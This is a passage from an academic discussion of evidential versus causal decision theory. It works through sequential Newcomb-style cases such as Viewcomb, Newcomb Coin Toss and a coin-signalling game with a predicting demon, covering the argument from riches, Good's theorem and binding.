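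Wells doesn't say what Casey would do if she refused to pay. She might go back and forth forever without placing a bet. But whenever she hears bad news and then backs the Red Sox, the Yankees win, and she loses $1 when she could have gained $1. She can avoid this for the whole series by paying one small fee, so she pays it and backs the Yankees in every game. Eva does the same, and they end up with the same amount of money.

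Arntzenius considers instability a more serious problem for CDT than the argument from riches, and he developed his new theory to escape it. Because of instability, the fee version also cannot be used to turn the argument from riches against EDT. Wells designed his two-stage problem to avoid instability by giving the causalist an option that dominates the alternative whatever she expects to do.

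## Viewcomb: paying not to look in the box

Newcomb's problem can be given a second stage by letting the agent look into the opaque box before she chooses. In the version that Wells calls Viewcomb, looking is free, but she must pay a small fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecast yesterday only whether she would end up taking one box or two. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* had already described a version with no fee, in which the experimenter offers a peek under the opaque box and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Isaacs and Levinstein call their version, with a $1 fee, Optional Newcomb and assume that the predictor can also foresee whether the agent will pay.

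### Reasoning backwards

To work out what a reflective agent will do, we start with her last choice. If Eva, a reflective evidentialist, has looked, she takes both boxes whatever she saw, as evidentialists do when both boxes are transparent, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. If she has paid not to look, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem and takes one box.

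Eva knows at the first stage that she will take both boxes if she looks and only one if she pays not to. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, looking is worth $101,000 to her and paying is worth $900,000 minus the fee, so she will pay up to $799,000. The limit rises with the predictor's reliability, from $19,000 when it is right 51% of the time to $999,000 when it is never wrong.

Eva would pay $799,000 to avoid seeing something she will find out anyway as soon as she opens the box, even though she doesn't think looking would make the money disappear.

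Casey, a reflective causalist, takes both boxes whether or not she looks, and whatever she sees. She looks, and wouldn't pay even a cent to avoid it, because paying would only cost her the fee.

### Good's theorem

Eva's refusal to look conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow summarize it as advice to look before you leap if looking is free, meaning that looking takes no money or time and loses you no opportunities.

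They illustrate it with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum, that wins or loses $1. Suppose the agent gives the horse an even chance, so the bet is worth nothing to her on average. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse wins 70% of the time after a good forecast and 30% of the time after a bad one. If she listens first, she will bet only after a good forecast, when the bet is worth $0.40 on average. Listening is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.40 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.20. Even an unreliable tipster wouldn't hurt her, because she could ignore him.

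The general proof compares two averages. Let E stand for each thing the agent might observe, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of option A once she has observed it. Then:

Σ P(E) · max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) · EU(A | E)

On the left, she picks the best option for each observation, while on the right she picks one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because she could pick the same option whatever she observes. Skyrms found a version of the idea in a manuscript that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change anything that matters to the outcome, and the agent must be sure that she will learn from what she sees and then choose the best option. Eva satisfies both conditions but still refuses to look.

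The proof fails for Eva because it uses the same probabilities, P(E), on both sides. According to Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, EDT would need each observation to be as likely given that the agent looks as given that she chooses without looking. For Eva, the probability of an empty box is 10% given that she pays and takes one box, but 90% given that she looks.

Schwarz shows that the formula can greatly overstate the value of looking. Suppose Eva is sure that she will take one box without looking, so she is 90% confident that the million is there. The left side of the formula then gives looking a value of 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000. But Eva would take looking as strong evidence of an empty box, so for her it is worth only $101,000.

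Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for CDT in general. If he is right, and if rational people always accept free information, Viewcomb counts heavily against EDT. Both claims are open to doubt. In one of Schwarz's cases, a predictor puts $1 in a black box if it expects the agent to look out of a window to see whether it is raining. Otherwise it puts $2 in a white box. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 to her on average. If she looks, she will conclude that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by her present estimate. A causalist will therefore prefer not to look, even though looking is free.

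Ahmed and Salow give an example with no predictor. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance tells the agent where the hand is only to within one position on either side. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand is. She can't correct for this by picking the middle position, because she can't tell which three positions her glance has left open. She would do better not to look and not to bet.

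Ahmed and Salow conclude that the advice to look first is not a platitude. They propose the weaker principle that you should make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. Looking is useful when it lets you do this. In Viewcomb, Eva would most like to take one box whatever it contains, and looking would lead her to take two, so the weaker principle gives her no reason to look. Good's theorem shows that EDT treats information strangely, but showing that Eva is irrational takes a further argument.

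### Who gets rich

The argument from riches might supply one. Wells compares Eva and Casey with a follower of the insane theory, who looks into the box and then takes only that box, whatever she sees inside. Suppose the fee is $1,000 and the predictor is right about 90% of each player's final choices.

| | Average winnings | Average if she had looked and taken both boxes, with the same contents |
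|---|---|---|
| Eva pays and takes one box | $899,000 | $901,000 |
| Casey looks and takes both boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| The insane theorist looks and takes one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Causalists can't use these figures against EDT, because Eva is much richer than Casey even after paying the fee. The extra stage changes neither side's position. Eva can still ask why Casey isn't rich, and Casey can still give the opportunity defence, because neither looking nor paying would have put a million in her box.

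The insane theorist is richer than Eva by exactly the fee. Wells denies that this shows good judgement, because she leaves $1,000 behind even when she can see that the other box is empty. In his view she gets rich because the predictor favours people like her. (He says everyone agrees that one shouldn't take only an empty box, but functional decision theorists would take it.)

This answer doesn't quite work as it stands. Eva finds the million just as often as the insane theorist does, so the two meet Wells's condition of equal circumstances, as Watson and Dudley do in Coin Toss. Wells notices this and suggests a stricter condition. He is inclined to think that average wealth is no evidence about rationality in any problem that disadvantages one of the decisions, as Viewcomb disadvantages two-boxing.

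A causalist can give a simpler answer using the last column of the table. With the boxes they actually had, both Eva and the insane theorist would have averaged $901,000 by looking and taking everything. The insane theorist loses $1,000 by leaving the second box, and Eva loses another $1,000 by paying the fee. So the gap between them shows at most that Eva wasted her fee, not that it is wise to take an empty box. Even that conclusion assumes the contents would have been the same if she had looked. Casey would assume this, but Eva, who judges her options by the evidence they provide, has no reason to.

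### Binding

Eva would still prefer the insane theorist's plan to her own. As Isaacs and Levinstein explain, she pays to stop herself from making a later choice she now expects to regret. If she could commit to taking one box whatever she saw, she would not pay the fee.

An agent can *bind* herself if she can fix a later choice in advance so that she can't depart from it. In Wells's example, she writes her choices for both stages on a card, hands it to a proxy, and watches from a soundproof glass cell while the proxy carries them out. In Viewcomb, Eva would write "look, then take one box", which has an evidential expected value of $900,000. Casey would write "look, then take both boxes", which she would have done anyway.

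Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes this ability from willpower. An agent who can bind herself in his sense has extra options, each leading straight to the outcome of a whole plan. Willpower would give Eva no extra options. It would let her stick to any plan she made, but if she took one box after seeing the contents, she would no longer be following EDT at the second stage. Without the card, she can't choose "look, then take one box". Wells here follows the philosopher John Pollock, who held that something is an option for an agent only if she is certain that she will do it if she tries.

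### The Binding Principle

The idea that binding could excuse a decision theory comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which discusses puzzles that involve infinity. In one of them, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so EDT and CDT both recommend accepting each one. She therefore eats the whole apple and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden.

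Arntzenius and colleagues think the puzzle shows how useful binding can be, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves are open to exploitation. They don't blame the theories for this. Meacham turns this into the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

The principle would excuse Eva's fee in Viewcomb. Meacham shows that it would also defend evidentialists against two older replies to the argument from riches. Evidentialists end up poor when both boxes are transparent, but before seeing the contents they would have bound themselves to take one box if they could. In Arntzenius's baseball bet, they would have bound themselves to back the Yankees. The principle would not help causalists in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before they were born, because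 no commitment of theirs could have influenced it. The argument from riches would therefore still stand against CDT.

Causalists might still find the principle tempting. Meacham describes a man who starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death is probably waiting in whichever city he will reach. Each time he gets closer to one city, he grows more confident that Death is there and turns back. Under CDT he can spend four hours going back and forth in the desert. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and keep walking.

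Wells and Meacham both reject the principle for much the same reason. A decision problem is defined partly by its options, so an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem from one who can't. Wells asks why good results when agents can bind themselves should make up for bad results when they can't. Meacham compares the principle to an excuse for CDT that appeals to coin tosses. The man who fears Death could survive half the time by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, but this doesn't tell him what to do if he has no coin. Meacham adds that omniscience would be useful too, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice by saying that an omniscient agent wouldn't need it.

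Wells also objects that if evidentialists do worse than causalists in a problem where neither can bind themselves, that inability can't explain the difference, because both groups have it. An evidentialist could answer that the inability matters only to people who will later want to abandon their plans. That seems correct, but it doesn't help EDT much. Eva expects to abandon her plan because she follows EDT, while Casey prefers two boxes whatever she sees.

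So Arntzenius and colleagues think a bad result for an unbound agent shows that she lacks a useful ability, while Wells and Meacham think it counts against the theory, because a theory's advice is supposed to suit the abilities agents actually have. The second view seems better, since people often can't bind themselves and still need to know what to do.

### A weaker principle and a different theory

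Meacham does accept a more modest principle, "Ought Implies Can (Binding)", on which it is unfair to hold a bad result against one decision theory if no theory can avoid that result without binding. This principle doesn't excuse Eva's fee, because CDT avoids the fee without binding. An evidentialist may answer that the fee isn't a bad result, since people who pay it end up $798,000 richer than Casey on average.

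Wells has another worry, which doesn't depend on the fee. If Eva could choose which theory to follow in Viewcomb, EDT would recommend the insane theory. A theory can recommend a rival without being defective, since someone who expects to forget important facts or acquire worse values has good reason to commit herself in advance. But Eva expects to stay rational, keep her values and forget nothing, so Wells finds it anomalous that she would still want to follow another theory. Meacham points out that CDT would likewise recommend a rival to Eve, one that stops her after finitely many pieces of apple.

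To show that a theory can avoid disaster in such cases without binding, Meacham constructs *cohesive decision theory*. On this theory, an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had had the chance. He starts with complete strategies, each of which specifies what to do in every decision problem the agent could face. In the evidential version, the value of a strategy S is

Σ P₀(w | S) · u₀(w)

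where w ranges over the possible ways the world could be, and P₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and values. She finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it recommends in her present situation. She need not have made any plan beforehand or have unusual willpower.

In Viewcomb, the plan "look, then take one box" scores $900,000, more than either Eva's plan or Casey's. An agent who follows the evidential version of the theory therefore does not pay the fee, and takes one box after looking. The theory also allows Eve to stop eating in time.

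Some people object that an agent should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed at the start. Meacham replies that a strategy can take new information into account, since it can include different acts for different observations. The initial beliefs determine which strategy is best. But he admits that the theory has strange results. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to the theory she should go, even though she doesn't expect to follow the rest of the strategy. And an agent who looks into the box in Viewcomb and finds it empty must leave the $1,000 on the table because the best strategy requires it, even if she never adopted that strategy.

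## Newcomb Coin Toss: a two-stage problem with a fair coin

In Viewcomb, the predictor favours one-boxers so heavily that Eva stays richer than Casey even after paying the fee, so the case does not count against evidentialists. Wells removes this favouritism in Newcomb Coin Toss by letting a fair coin decide what is in the box. The new case adds a predictor and a light to his one-stage Coin Toss, in which Watson took a box for free and Dudley paid $3,000 for it. The predictor affects only what the agent sees if she looks at the light.

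### The coin, the predictor and the light

As in Coin Toss, a distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether the box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The predictor then forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. It knows what is in the box, and sets the light as follows:

| | Predictor expects her to take the box for free | Predictor expects her to buy the box |
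|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Predictor tosses a fair coin: on for heads, off for tails |
| Box holds the invoice | Predictor tosses a fair coin: on for heads, off for tails | Light off |

The agent now makes two choices. She can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to go ahead without seeing it. Then she either buys the box or takes it for free. Her final balance depends on these choices and on what the distributor put in the box:

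| | Cheque | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take it for free | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Look, then buy it | +$3,000 | −$7,000 |
| Pay the fee, then take it for free | +$4,000 | −$6,000 |
| Pay the fee, then buy it | +$1,000 | −$9,000 |

Buying the box seems pointless, since the agent gets the same box either way. Before she sees the light, EDT and CDT agree that she shouldn't buy it, because her choice doesn't influence the distributor's coin or give her any evidence of how it landed. The cheque is therefore 50% likely whatever she does. Leaving the fee aside, taking the box for free is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000, the same averages as in Coin Toss.

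### Why an evidentialist buys after looking

The forecast and the contents of the box are independent, but both affect the light. Once the agent has seen the light, she can therefore learn something about the contents from the forecast. Similarly, a flat battery and an empty tank are independent faults, but if a car won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the light is on. If Eva, the reflective evidentialist, buys the box, the predictor expected her to. With that forecast, the light comes on only if the box holds the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that. With that forecast, the light always comes on for a cheque and half the time for an invoice, so the probability of the cheque is 2/3. Taking the box for free is then worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000,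 or about $2,667.

If the light is off and Eva takes the box for free, she is certain to lose $4,000, because with that forecast the light is always on when the box holds the cheque. If she buys the box, she has a 1/3 chance of getting the cheque, and her expected value is 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000, or about −$3,667. So Eva prefers buying the box by $333, whether the light is on or off.

The predictor need not be perfect. Wells works through the case with a predictor that Eva believes to be 99% reliable. Suppose again that the light is on, and that she buys. A predictor that expects her to buy turns the light on 25% of the time, and one that expects her to take the box for free turns it on 75% of the time. So:

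P(light on and predictor expected her to buy | she buys) = 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475

P(light on | she buys) = 0.2475 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.255

Dividing 0.2475 by 0.255 gives about 0.97, the probability that the predictor predicted she would buy, given the light and her choice. The probability that the box holds the cheque is 1 if the predictor predicted she would buy and 2/3 otherwise, so the probability of the cheque is about 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.99. The other probabilities are calculated in the same way.

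| | Light on | Light off | Before she sees the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the cheque if she buys | 99% | 33% | 50% |
| Probability of the cheque if she takes it for free | 67% | 1% | 50% |
| V(buy) | $2,900 | −$3,700 | −$2,000 |
| V(take for free) | $2,700 | −$3,900 | $1,000 |

Wells rounds the probabilities before he multiplies. Without rounding, buying is better by about $224 in both columns.

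An evidentialist might try to avoid this result by appealing to Eva's self-knowledge, but that would also commit them to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If Eva knows that she follows EDT, perhaps she can already tell what the predictor forecast, so buying the box would give her no further evidence. She would then take it for free after looking and have no reason to pay the fee. In Newcomb's problem, the same self-knowledge would mean that her choice gave her no further evidence about the prediction, so she would have to take both boxes. Some philosophers do defend a version of EDT that recommends two-boxing, and Wells sets them aside. They can't use the argument from riches against causalists, because agents who follow their version of EDT don't get the million.

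### The two agents at the first stage

Eva knows that she will buy the box if she looks at the light. If she pays the fee instead, she will learn nothing new before the second stage, so she will still prefer to take the box for free. Her expected values at the first stage are:

V(look) = 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

V(pay the fee) = 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000

She therefore pays. In fact she would pay any fee below $3,000, since that is what she would otherwise spend on the box.

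Casey, the reflective causalist, takes the box for free whatever the light shows. Let x be her probability for the cheque after she has looked. Then, in dollars:

U(buy) = 3,000x − 7,000(1 − x) = 10,000x − 7,000

U(take for free) = 6,000x − 4,000(1 − x) = 10,000x − 4,000

Taking the box for free is better by $3,000 for every value of x. Casey may well change her mind about the cheque when she sees the light, or while she deliberates, but this can't reverse her preference. So she can predict her later choice, unlike in the baseball bet. She expects to gain $1,000 by looking and to lose $1,000 by paying the fee, so she looks.

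Casey does the same thing whether the light is on or off, so it is of no use to her, but Eva gives up $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

### How reliable the predictor must be

Newcomb's problem divides the two theories as long as the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. Wells's payoffs require a much better predictor. The cheque is worth $10,000 more than the invoice and the box costs $3,000, so EDT recommends buying only if buying raises the probability of the cheque by more than 0.3. With a predictor of reliability r, the increase is the same whether the light is on or off:

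(2r − 1) / (3 + 4r − 4r²)

This is greater than 0.3 when r is above about 0.968.

| Predictor's reliability | Advantage of buying over taking for free, under V, after seeing the light |
|---|---|
| 100% | +$333 |
| 99% | +$224 |
| 97% | +$16 |
| 95% | −$179 |
| 90% | −$619 |

With a 90% predictor, Eva would look at the light, take the box for free and do as well as Casey. But lowering the price of the box restores the conflict. At 90% reliability, buying raises the probability of the cheque by about 0.238, so Eva would buy at any price below about $2,381. If the box cost $2,000 and the fee was $1,000, she would pay the fee and break even on average, while Casey would still gain $1,000. At a price of $1,000, a predictor that was right 70% of the time would be enough to produce the conflict. The objection that nobody could predict choices with 97% accuracy therefore does little to help an evidentialist.

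### Why Wells thinks the comparison is fair

Suppose Eva and Casey play this game every month, again forgetting the earlier rounds. Eva gains $4,000 in half of the months and loses $6,000 in the other half, while Casey gains $6,000 and loses $4,000 equally often. Both could have foreseen that after ten years, on average, Casey would have made $120,000 and Eva would have lost the same amount.

Casey can't have received better boxes, because the distributor's coin had landed before the predictor did anything. Wells concludes that Eva and Casey have an equal opportunity to succeed, so a new argument from riches is sound:

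- In Newcomb Coin Toss, reflective agents who follow CDT are richer, on average, than reflective agents who follow EDT.
- The best explanation of this fact is that CDT gives rational advice and EDT gives irrational advice.
- Therefore, in Newcomb Coin Toss, CDT gives rational advice and EDT gives irrational advice.

Wells sees no way out of the argument and gives up EDT. He also thinks it provides the answer Lewis wanted to give one-boxers who asked why he wasn't rich, which is that evidentialists may be rich when the game is fixed but are poor when it is fair.

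Lewis had found no consistent way to reward people in advance for a choice that is irrational under EDT. Wells doesn't need one, because nobody in Newcomb Coin Toss receives a reward in advance. Eva loses money by paying a fee that she should pay under EDT.

Wells describes the difference between the cases in terms of envy. In Newcomb's problem, Casey wishes she were Eva because the predictor is generous to people like Eva, but doesn't wish she chose as Eva does. In Newcomb Coin Toss, Eva envies Casey's choices. If Eva could count on choosing like Casey after seeing the light, she would keep the $2,000.

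The case also meets Bales's standard better than most, which leaves open whether a choice must cause a difference in the box or merely be evidence of one. Before the light is considered, the agent's decision to buy the box neither affects its contents nor is evidence of them. Evidentialists and causalists can therefore agree that Eva and Casey have equally good boxes on average.

### Buying and the same-information condition

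Arntzenius's baseball bet failed as an objection to EDT because he combined advice that EDT gives after an announcement with averages calculated before it. The figures for buying the box have the same pattern. Suppose one group always looks and buys the box, while another always looks and takes it for free. With a perfect predictor, the results over 1,000 rounds are as follows.

| | Rounds with the light on | Rounds with the light off | Average over all rounds |
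|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys | 250 rounds, +$3,000 each | 750 rounds, −$3,667 on average | −$2,000 |
| Always takes for free | 750 rounds, +$2,667 on average | 250 rounds, −$4,000 each | +$1,000 |

Both groups find the cheque in half the rounds, but the light is off in three quarters of the buyers' rounds and only a quarter of the other group's. Among people who have seen the same light, buyers do better, and an evidentialist can cite that comparison to defend buying.

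This comparison doesn't help with the fee, which Eva pays before she sees the light. As in the fee version of the baseball bet, she bases her decision on the same information she uses to predict her winnings.

It is unclear which of Eva's choices deserves blame. She never buys the box but takes it for free after paying the fee, as CDT would advise, and the fee is much less than the $3,000 she would otherwise spend. Weatherson points out that a causalist who expected to follow EDT at the second stage would also pay the fee. So the argument must be an objection to the advice EDT would have given Eva after she looked, even though she pays to avoid receiving that advice.

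Wells can accept this, because his conclusion is about the theory. An evidentialist follows the same theory at both stages, and she pays $2,000 at the first because of what the theory would recommend at the second. It would be strange to excuse the theory because its followers pay to protect themselves from it.

### If Eva can bind herself

The loss disappears if the agents can fix both choices in advance. Eva would write "look, then take it for free" on her card, hand the card to her proxy and average $1,000 a month, like Casey. Wells grants that the first premise of his argument is false in this version, but answers that one sound argument against EDT is enough and that the version without binding provides it. He rejects the Binding Principle, which would excuse the loss. Meacham's weaker principle doesn't excuse Eva's loss, because Casey can't bind herself either and still avoids it.

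Binding also brings back Wells's worry that EDT recommends its rivals. Eva would have chosen to follow the insane theory in Viewcomb, but in Newcomb Coin Toss she would choose to follow CDT, a result that an evidentialist may find harder to dismiss.

### Ahmed's reply

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has presented any decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists despite having the same opportunities. He holds that Wells's example generates four possible problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though they typically have better opportunities too. He adds that in another case, causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up worse off.

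Weatherson explains the complaint behind the first claim. When Eva and Casey decide whether to pay, Eva knows that she will follow EDT at the second stage, and Casey knows that she will follow CDT. They have different evidence about what will happen then, and this evidence is relevant to whether they should pay. Ahmed therefore thinks it unfair to compare their decisions at the first stage.

It may seem impossible for evidentialists to do at least as well in every part of a game that they lose overall. A simple division of the case, which may differ from Ahmed's own, shows how it can happen. Treat each stage as a separate problem, and compare only people who know the same things when they reach it. With a predictor that is 99% reliable, the average results are:

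| | Evidentialist | Causalist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the light, for someone who will buy if she looks | Pays the fee: −$1,000 | Pays the fee: −$1,000 |
| Before the light, for someone who will take it for free if she looks | Looks: +$1,000 | Looks: +$1,000 |
| After seeing the light on | Buys: +$2,900 | Takes it for free: +$2,700 |
| After seeing the light off | Buys: −$3,700 | Takes it for free: −$3,900 |

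No evidentialist does worse than a causalist in the same position. Before people see the light, the two theories give the same advice to people with the same expectations. Evidentialists do better after seeing it, but causalists can reply that the evidentialists' boxes were more likely to contain the cheque. Among people who see the light on, for example, 99% of buyers find the cheque, compared with 67% of those who take the box for free.

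Wells gets his result by comparing across rows. Eva expects to buy if she looks, so she pays the fee and averages −$1,000. Casey expects to take the box for free, so she looks and averages $1,000. Whether his argument works depends on whether they face the same problem.

Wells's definition of a circumstance partly supports Ahmed, because it concerns how the outcome depends on the agent's *present* choice. At the first stage, Eva's present choice is whether to look. If she looked, she would then buy the box and end up with $3,000 or −$7,000, whereas Casey would end up with $6,000 or −$4,000. Their boxes are equally good on average, but their circumstances at the first stage differ, so Wells's condition of equal circumstances, taken literally, seems to fail.

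He could reply that the condition should cover only what lies outside both of the agent's choices. We excuse people for bad circumstances that others impose on them, but Eva's expectation that she will buy the box is not such a circumstance. For example, two colleagues might earn the same salary. One knows that he will gamble away whatever he is paid on Friday, so he pays a friend $50 to look after the money until Monday. The other keeps his wages and spends them sensibly. The gambler is right to pay his friend, but it would be odd to say that his colleague had a better opportunity to save.

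The comparison favours Wells, but an evidentialist can resist it. Everyone, including the gambler, agrees that he shouldn't gamble, whereas Eva will think she should buy the box after seeing the light, because she will then have evidence that buyers do better. She will think that Casey is making the mistake. If Wells counts Eva's later choice against her from the start, he assumes part of what he wants to prove.

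But he doesn't have to assume it, because he can start with the difference in wealth and ask what explains it. Ahmed answers that Eva and Casey expect to choose differently later. That is true, but they expect this only because Eva and Casey follow different theories, so the difference between EDT and CDT still explains the difference in wealth. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can offer a rival explanation, which is that the opaque box usually holds more for one-boxers. Eva can't offer a comparable explanation, because her box is as good as Casey's.

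### Weatherson's rejoinder

Weatherson doubts that Ahmed can consistently make this complaint, because evidentialists and causalists also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem. The causalist expects to take both boxes and so thinks that the opaque one is empty, while the evidentialist expects to take only the opaque box and so thinks that it is full of money. Weatherson argues that if different beliefs about one's own choices make an argument from riches unfair, then the argument is also unfair in Newcomb's problem, the case for which evidentialists designed it.

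This isn't decisive, because on Weatherson's own account Ahmed objects only to a difference in belief that is relevant to the agent's present decision, and the two cases differ in that respect. To calculate V in Newcomb's problem, an agent supposes in turn that she takes one box and that she takes two. How likely she thinks she is to do either makes no difference. Each option therefore has the same V for Eva, who expects to take one box, as for Casey, who expects to take two. In Newcomb Coin Toss, V(look) is −$2,000 for someone who expects to buy the box afterwards and $1,000 for someone who doesn't. An evidentialist can therefore say that Eva and Casey face the same choice in Newcomb's problem but different choices about the fee.

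The distinction is principled, since an agent decides between her present options but can only predict her later ones, but it relies on the evidentialist's way of evaluating options. A causalist who compares people's winnings will be more interested in whether their beliefs reflect a difference in what was available to them. Casey's pessimism about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is usually correct, because the predictor has usually left it empty. Eva's pessimism about looking at the light has nothing to do with what is in her box. Ahmed thinks the difference in belief is harmless in Casey's case and unfair in Eva's, but it goes with a difference in money only in Casey's.

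Eva does even worse if she starts with the same belief as Casey. Suppose she isn't reflective and, like Casey, expects to take the box for free after looking. She then has no reason to pay the fee. She looks, finds to her surprise that she now prefers to buy the box, and averages −$2,000 a month, $1,000 worse than before. An evidentialist can blame these losses on her false belief about herself. But a true belief only reduces the losses, and she can make this mistake only because EDT's recommendation changes when she sees the light.

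Weatherson and Wells also use the case for different purposes. Wells endorses arguments from riches when opportunities are equal, and uses one to reject EDT. Weatherson is wrong to say that Wells merely assumes, for the sake of a reductio, that such arguments work. Weatherson himself draws the more modest conclusion that Wells's case shows arguments from riches are no good, and he doesn't want to use them against EDT or any other theory.

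### Losses on the causalist's side

If Ahmed's last claim is right, and causalists can also end up poorer than evidentialists when both have the same opportunities, then the rule behind Wells's argument refutes CDT as well as EDT. Wells would then have to find an unequal opportunity in Ahmed's case or weaken his rule. Weatherson could treat Ahmed's case as further evidence that such arguments prove too much.

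Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, gives a general reason to expect trouble for CDT in sequential problems. While an agent is choosing, CDT ignores what an option indicates about things it doesn't affect, but once she has chosen, the same evidence bears on her later decisions. Casey, for example, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem without treating her choice as evidence about the million. If someone then offers her a bet on whether the unopened opaque box is empty, she will treat her choice as excellent evidence that it is. Ahmed argues that this change makes it possible to construct sequential problems in which following CDT guarantees a loss. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on actions they are still considering, which entitles them to ignore connections that any observer can see.

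However, Ahmed's complaint about Wells's case makes it harder for him to press this kind of objection. If Eva and Casey can't be compared because they expect to make different choices later, causalists can give the same excuse when they do worse than evidentialists in a problem with several stages. Ahmed might answer that an agent suffers a guaranteed loss if she herself could have done better, whatever happened, by making a different series of choices, so no comparison between two people is needed.

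But this is also true of Eva. The plan "look, then take it for free" would leave her $2,000 better off than what she does, whether the box holds the cheque or the invoice. Wells could have made his point without mentioning Casey. Eva would have to reply that she can't carry out that plan, because she would abandon it as soon as she saw the light. So the complaint that she and Casey face different problems raises the question about binding again, and a causalist who can't bind herself may use the same reply to excuse her losses.

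Philosophers have accused both EDT and CDT of *dynamic inconsistency*, which roughly means that the theory's advice at one time conflicts with its advice at another. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions about agents' beliefs that make these charges succeed also make them succeed against every other theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates. An evidentialist can use this result to resist the claim that sequential problems count against her theory in particular. But Eva still loses $2,000 in Newcomb Coin Toss, and Casey follows a theory that avoids this loss.

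The exchange leaves evidentialists with a narrower argument from riches. They can't say that a theory is mistaken whenever its followers foreseeably end up poorer, because in Newcomb Coin Toss evidentialists end up poorer. They can say that the comparison must be between people with the same expectations about their later choices, and Newcomb's problem meets this condition because it has no later choices. But the restriction protects causalists in sequential problems as much as it protects Eva. It also wouldn't help evidentialists if they did worse in a game where everyone had the same relevant expectations, which is the kind of game Weatherson set out to build.

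## The coin-signalling game: a demon who guesses from your choice

In Weatherson's game each player makes only one choice, so nobody pays a fee because of what she expects to do later. He adapted it from signalling games, which game theorists use to study how people's acts reveal what they know. Lewis described such games in *Convention* (1969), and in 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps analysed versions in which the two sides have opposed interests.

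The chooser sees how a fair coin landed, but a demon doesn't. The chooser then picks Up or Down, and the demon sees this choice and guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants only to guess correctly, while the chooser's payoff depends on the coin, the choice and the guess. Weatherson states the payoffs in units of utility, which we can treat as dollars.

| Coin | Chooser's pick | Demon guesses Heads | Demon guesses Tails |
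|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | $40 | $400 |
| Heads | Down | $0 | $0 |
| Tails | Up | $40 | $28 |
| Tails | Down | $0 | $44 |

Before the game starts, the demon predicts the chooser's whole strategy, meaning what she would pick on Heads and on Tails. Her pick can't affect this prediction, but it can affect the demon's guess about how the coin landed. If the demon expects Up on Heads and Down on Tails, for example, it will take Up as a sign of Heads. If it expects the same pick either way, her pick gives no evidence about the coin, so the demon guesses by tossing a coin of its own, even if she makes the pick it didn't expect.

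Weatherson assumes that the demon always predicts correctly, because this makes the arithmetic easiest. Readers who find perfect prediction too close to backwards causation may give the demon a tiny chance of error instead.

### What each player earns

On Heads, everyone should play Up, which pays at least $40, while Down pays nothing. The demon knows this, so its predictions about different choosers can differ only over Tails. If the coin does land Tails, there are four possibilities:

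- The demon predicted Up and the chooser plays Up. The demon guesses at random, so she averages ($40 + $28) / 2 = $34.
- The demon predicted Up and she plays Down. The demon is surprised and guesses at random, so she averages ($0 + $44) / 2 = $22.
- The demon predicted Down and she plays Up. The demon wrongly concludes that the coin landed Heads, so she gets $40.
- The demon predicted Down and she plays Down. The demon correctly guesses Tails, so she gets $44.

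| After Tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Play Up | $34 | $40 |
| Play Down | $22 | $44 |

Suppose that Erica and Chloe, from Gallow's dialogue, play this game many times. Erica follows EDT. If she plays Up after Tails, the demon predicted Up, and if she plays Down, it predicted Down. V is therefore $34 for Up and $44 for Down, so she plays Down. When the coin lands Heads, the demon takes her Up as a sign of Heads because it expects her to play Down after Tails. She then gets only $40, so she averages ($40 + $44) / 2 = $42 per game.

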